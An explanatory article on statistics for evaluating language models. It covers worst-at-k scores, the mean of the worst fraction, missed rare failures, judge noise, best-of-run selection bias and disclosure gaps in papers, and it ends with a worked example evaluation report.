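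Worst-at-k is the expected lowest score among k answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. An evaluator who has more than k answers to a prompt can estimate its worst-at-k by taking the lowest score in every group of k and averaging the results. The poem's scores of 3, 5 and 7 form three pairs, whose lowest scores are 3, 3 and 5, so its worst-at-2 is 3.67.

| Prompt | Scores | Average | Worst-at-2 | Worst-at-3 |
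|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note to a neighbour | 7, 6, 8 | 7 | 6.33 | 6 |
| Why the sky is blue, for a child | 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Poem about a closed factory | 7, 3, 5 | 5 | 3.67 | 3 |
| Three days in Lisbon | 8, 8, 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| **All prompts** | | 7 | 6.25 | 5.75 |

Worst-at-k falls as k grows, so a report has to state k. On pass/fail tasks, it is the chance that all k attempts pass. A model that passes a task 90% of the time passes it five times in a row 59% of the time.

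OpenAI used worst-at-k in HealthBench, its 2025 benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop the benchmark and that answers are graded against physician-written rubrics. OpenAI's o3 model averaged 0.60, compared with 0.32 for the older GPT-4o. According to TechRound, when each model answered the same question 16 times, the worst score could be a third below the average. A drop of that size would give o3 a worst-at-16 score of about 0.40.

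Later HealthBench results are mostly averages. A chart from OpenAI gives 59.8% for o3 and 57.6% for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports the mean of 4,200 grades per model on a newer version, HealthBench Professional. These averages can't show whether the gap between typical and worst answers has narrowed since 2025.

### The mean of the worst fraction

The lowest score in a set depends on a single answer. The mean of the worst fraction of scores, such as the worst 20%, is steadier and is known in finance as conditional value at risk. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) used it for agents that collect trade records from a deliberately unreliable data service. They scored each result from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the correct records. They ran each model 50 times, on ten seeded variations of each of five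 tasks.

| Measure | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.930 | 0.924 |
| Mean of the worst 20% | 0.720 | 0.799 |
| Lowest score | 0.00 | 0.787 |
| Runs scoring at least 0.9 | 72% | 60% |

The means are almost equal, but GPT-5 produced more very good runs and Haiku had no very bad ones. The difference in the worst 20% is uncertain because each model had only ten runs. If GPT-5 had scored 0.79 instead of 0 on one run, the two models would have tied on that measure.

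Taking the worst fraction of all answers also mixes unlucky samples with hard prompts. In the four-prompt table, the worst quarter of the 12 answers is two poems and one Lisbon plan. A model that writes equally weak poems every time will still fill this group with poems. Worst-at-k compares answers to the same prompt, so the gap between it and the average measures inconsistency.

### Failures that a small sample misses

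If 5% of a model's answers to a prompt contain a serious failure, there is a 95% chance that a single sampled answer contains none. For k independent answers, the chance that none contains a failure is 0.95ᵏ.

| Answers to the prompt | Chance of seeing no failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 59 | 5% |

Finding no failure in 20 answers is weak evidence of safety. At 95% confidence, it rules out only failure rates above about 14%. The evidence is weaker still if the judge misses some failures. For a model that fails 5% of the time, the chance of finding no failure in 20 answers is 36% if the judge catches every failure and 44% if it catches only 80% of them.

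If a failure affects 5% of answers to every prompt, one answer to each of 80 prompts will include at least one failure 98% of the time. If the failure occurs on only one of the 80 prompts, such as a question about a particular drug, only more answers to that prompt will raise the chance of finding it.

### Judge noise and the lowest score

Suppose a model writes five answers that all deserve a 7, and the judge's scores have random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean of the five scores is 7 on average, but only the noise determines which answer scores lowest. If the noise follows a bell curve, the lowest of the five scores is on average 1.163 standard deviations below 7. That is 7 − 1.163 × 0.5, or about 6.42, which is 0.58 too low.

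| Equally good answers | Average error in the lowest score |
|---|---|
| 2 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.58 |
| 10 | −0.77 |
| 20 | −0.93 |

Collecting more answers increases this error, even though it makes the mean more precise. Averaging four judge calls per answer would halve the noise and reduce the error for five answers to 0.29. Another option is to rescore the lowest-scoring answer and use only the new scores, which are not biased by the selection. If the answers differ in quality, though, noise may have given the lowest score to one that isn't the worst, so the new scores will tend to be higher than the worst answer deserves.

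Judge noise distorts the worst score most when the answers are nearly equal in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of five should average 1.16 points below the mean. Judge noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 raises the combined standard deviation to √(1 + 0.25), or 1.12, and the gap to 1.30. The noise adds 0.14 points to the gap, compared with 0.58 for identical answers. A noisy judge therefore lowers a consistent model's worst score more than an inconsistent model's, which makes the consistent model's advantage look smaller than it is.

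HealthBench's figures include this effect to some degree. The lowest of 16 draws averages 1.77 standard deviations below the mean, so a fall from 0.60 to 0.40 would imply a standard deviation of about 0.11 between answers to the same question, including any grader noise.

### Choosing the best run

The same arithmetic applies when someone runs a whole benchmark evaluation five times and publishes the best score. On average, that score will be 1.163 standard deviations too high. In Podivilov and colleagues' test of a coding agent, the standard deviation between runs was 0.94 points, so publishing the best of five would add about 1.1 points.

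Developers can also test several versions of a model and publish only the best score. Messing cites research that found 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before the model's launch, and Meta published only the top variant's score. To estimate how much this could inflate a rating, Messing resampled 4,676 Arena comparisons, with a median of 163 per model. The results are in Elo points, a rating scale from chess on which a 56-point lead means winning about 58% of comparisons.

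| Scoring method | Inflation in the 4,676 comparisons | Projected for 3,464 votes per model |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 45 | 10 |
| One judge, one wording | 56 | 41 |
| Three judges, five wordings | 32 | 7 |

More votes remove most of the inflation for human voting and the panel, but much of it remains with a single judge because a developer can still benefit from that judge's preferences. An evaluator avoids selection bias by fixing the number of runs in advance and averaging all of them. If the evaluator wants to pick the best version, the published score for that version should come from a new run, ideally on new prompts.

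### What papers disclose

Readers can't check for any of this unless papers describe how they ran their evaluations. For the 227 papers whose reported gains came up earlier, Anand also had an automated coder record what they disclosed:

| Disclosure | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Name of the judge model | 91.2% |
| Number of prompts | 70.0% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 45.8% |
| Version of the judge | 38.8% |
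| Whether the evaluation was repeated | 19.8% |
| Control of the order of answers | 15.9% |

(One caption in the paper gives the number of papers as 92.) Anand calls the 19.8% an upper bound, because it also counts papers that repeated judge calls only to swap the order of the answers. A person who checked 30 of the papers without seeing the automated results found statements of repeated judge calls in five (16.7%), while the automated coder found such statements in six. The figure for judge versions is less reliable, because the person found a version in 73% of the same 30 papers and the automated coder in 53%. The audit measures only what the papers report, and some authors may have repeated their evaluations without saying so.

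A reader needs to know at least the judge and the number of prompts to estimate the smallest difference a benchmark could detect. Only 64.3% of the papers gave both.

### An example report

Ayyagari proposes that leaderboard operators run each judge at least five times, publish an interval for how often its verdicts change, use more than one judge and state which neighbouring ranks the data can separate. Judging every answer five times is expensive, but repeating the judgments on a random subset is usually enough to estimate judge noise and leaves more of the budget for new answers.

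The report below describes an invented evaluation of one model. A comparison of two models would also include the paired interval for the difference between them.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimate the quality of model A's replies to customer requests |
| Prompts | 120, a random sample of last year's 3,000 requests |
| Answers per prompt | 5, for a total of 600 |
| Runs | One, planned in advance; no results discarded |
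| Sampling settings | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95, limit of 2,000 tokens; a different seed for each answer; service logs confirm the settings |
| Judges | Three models from three developers, with dated versions and full instructions in an appendix; scale from 1 to 10 |
| Calls per answer | One per judge, plus two more per judge on 100 random answers; 2,400 calls in total, with stored replies switched off |
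| Failed calls | 7, all repeated successfully |
| Average score | 7.2 (6.8, 7.1 and 7.7 from the three judges) |
| Main 95% interval | 7.0 to 7.4; covers new requests of this kind, new answers and judge noise, but only for these three judges |
| Interval for these 120 prompts only | 7.1 to 7.3 |
| Interval that also covers other judges | About 6.2 to 8.2 |
| Spread | Standard deviation of 0.8 between answers to the same prompt; judge noise of 0.5 per call |
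| Worst answers | Worst-at-5 of 6.3; 9 of the 600 answers scored below 4, and a person read all nine |
| Human check | On 100 random answers, people scored 0.4 points lower than the judges, with a standard error of 0.12; the scores above are uncorrected |

The main interval comes from the 120 prompt averages, which have a standard deviation of 1.10. Dividing by √120 gives a standard error of 0.10, and going about two standard errors to each side of the mean gives an interval of 7.0 to 7.4.

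To generalize beyond these three judges, the evaluator divides the variance between their averages, 0.21, by three and adds the result to the squared standard error, 0.01. The standard error becomes √(0.01 + 0.07), or 0.28. Three judges are too few to estimate precisely how much judges differ, so the interval extends about 3.5 standard errors to each side instead of two. It still doesn't account for any bias that all judges share, and the human check suggests that these three score about 0.4 points too high.
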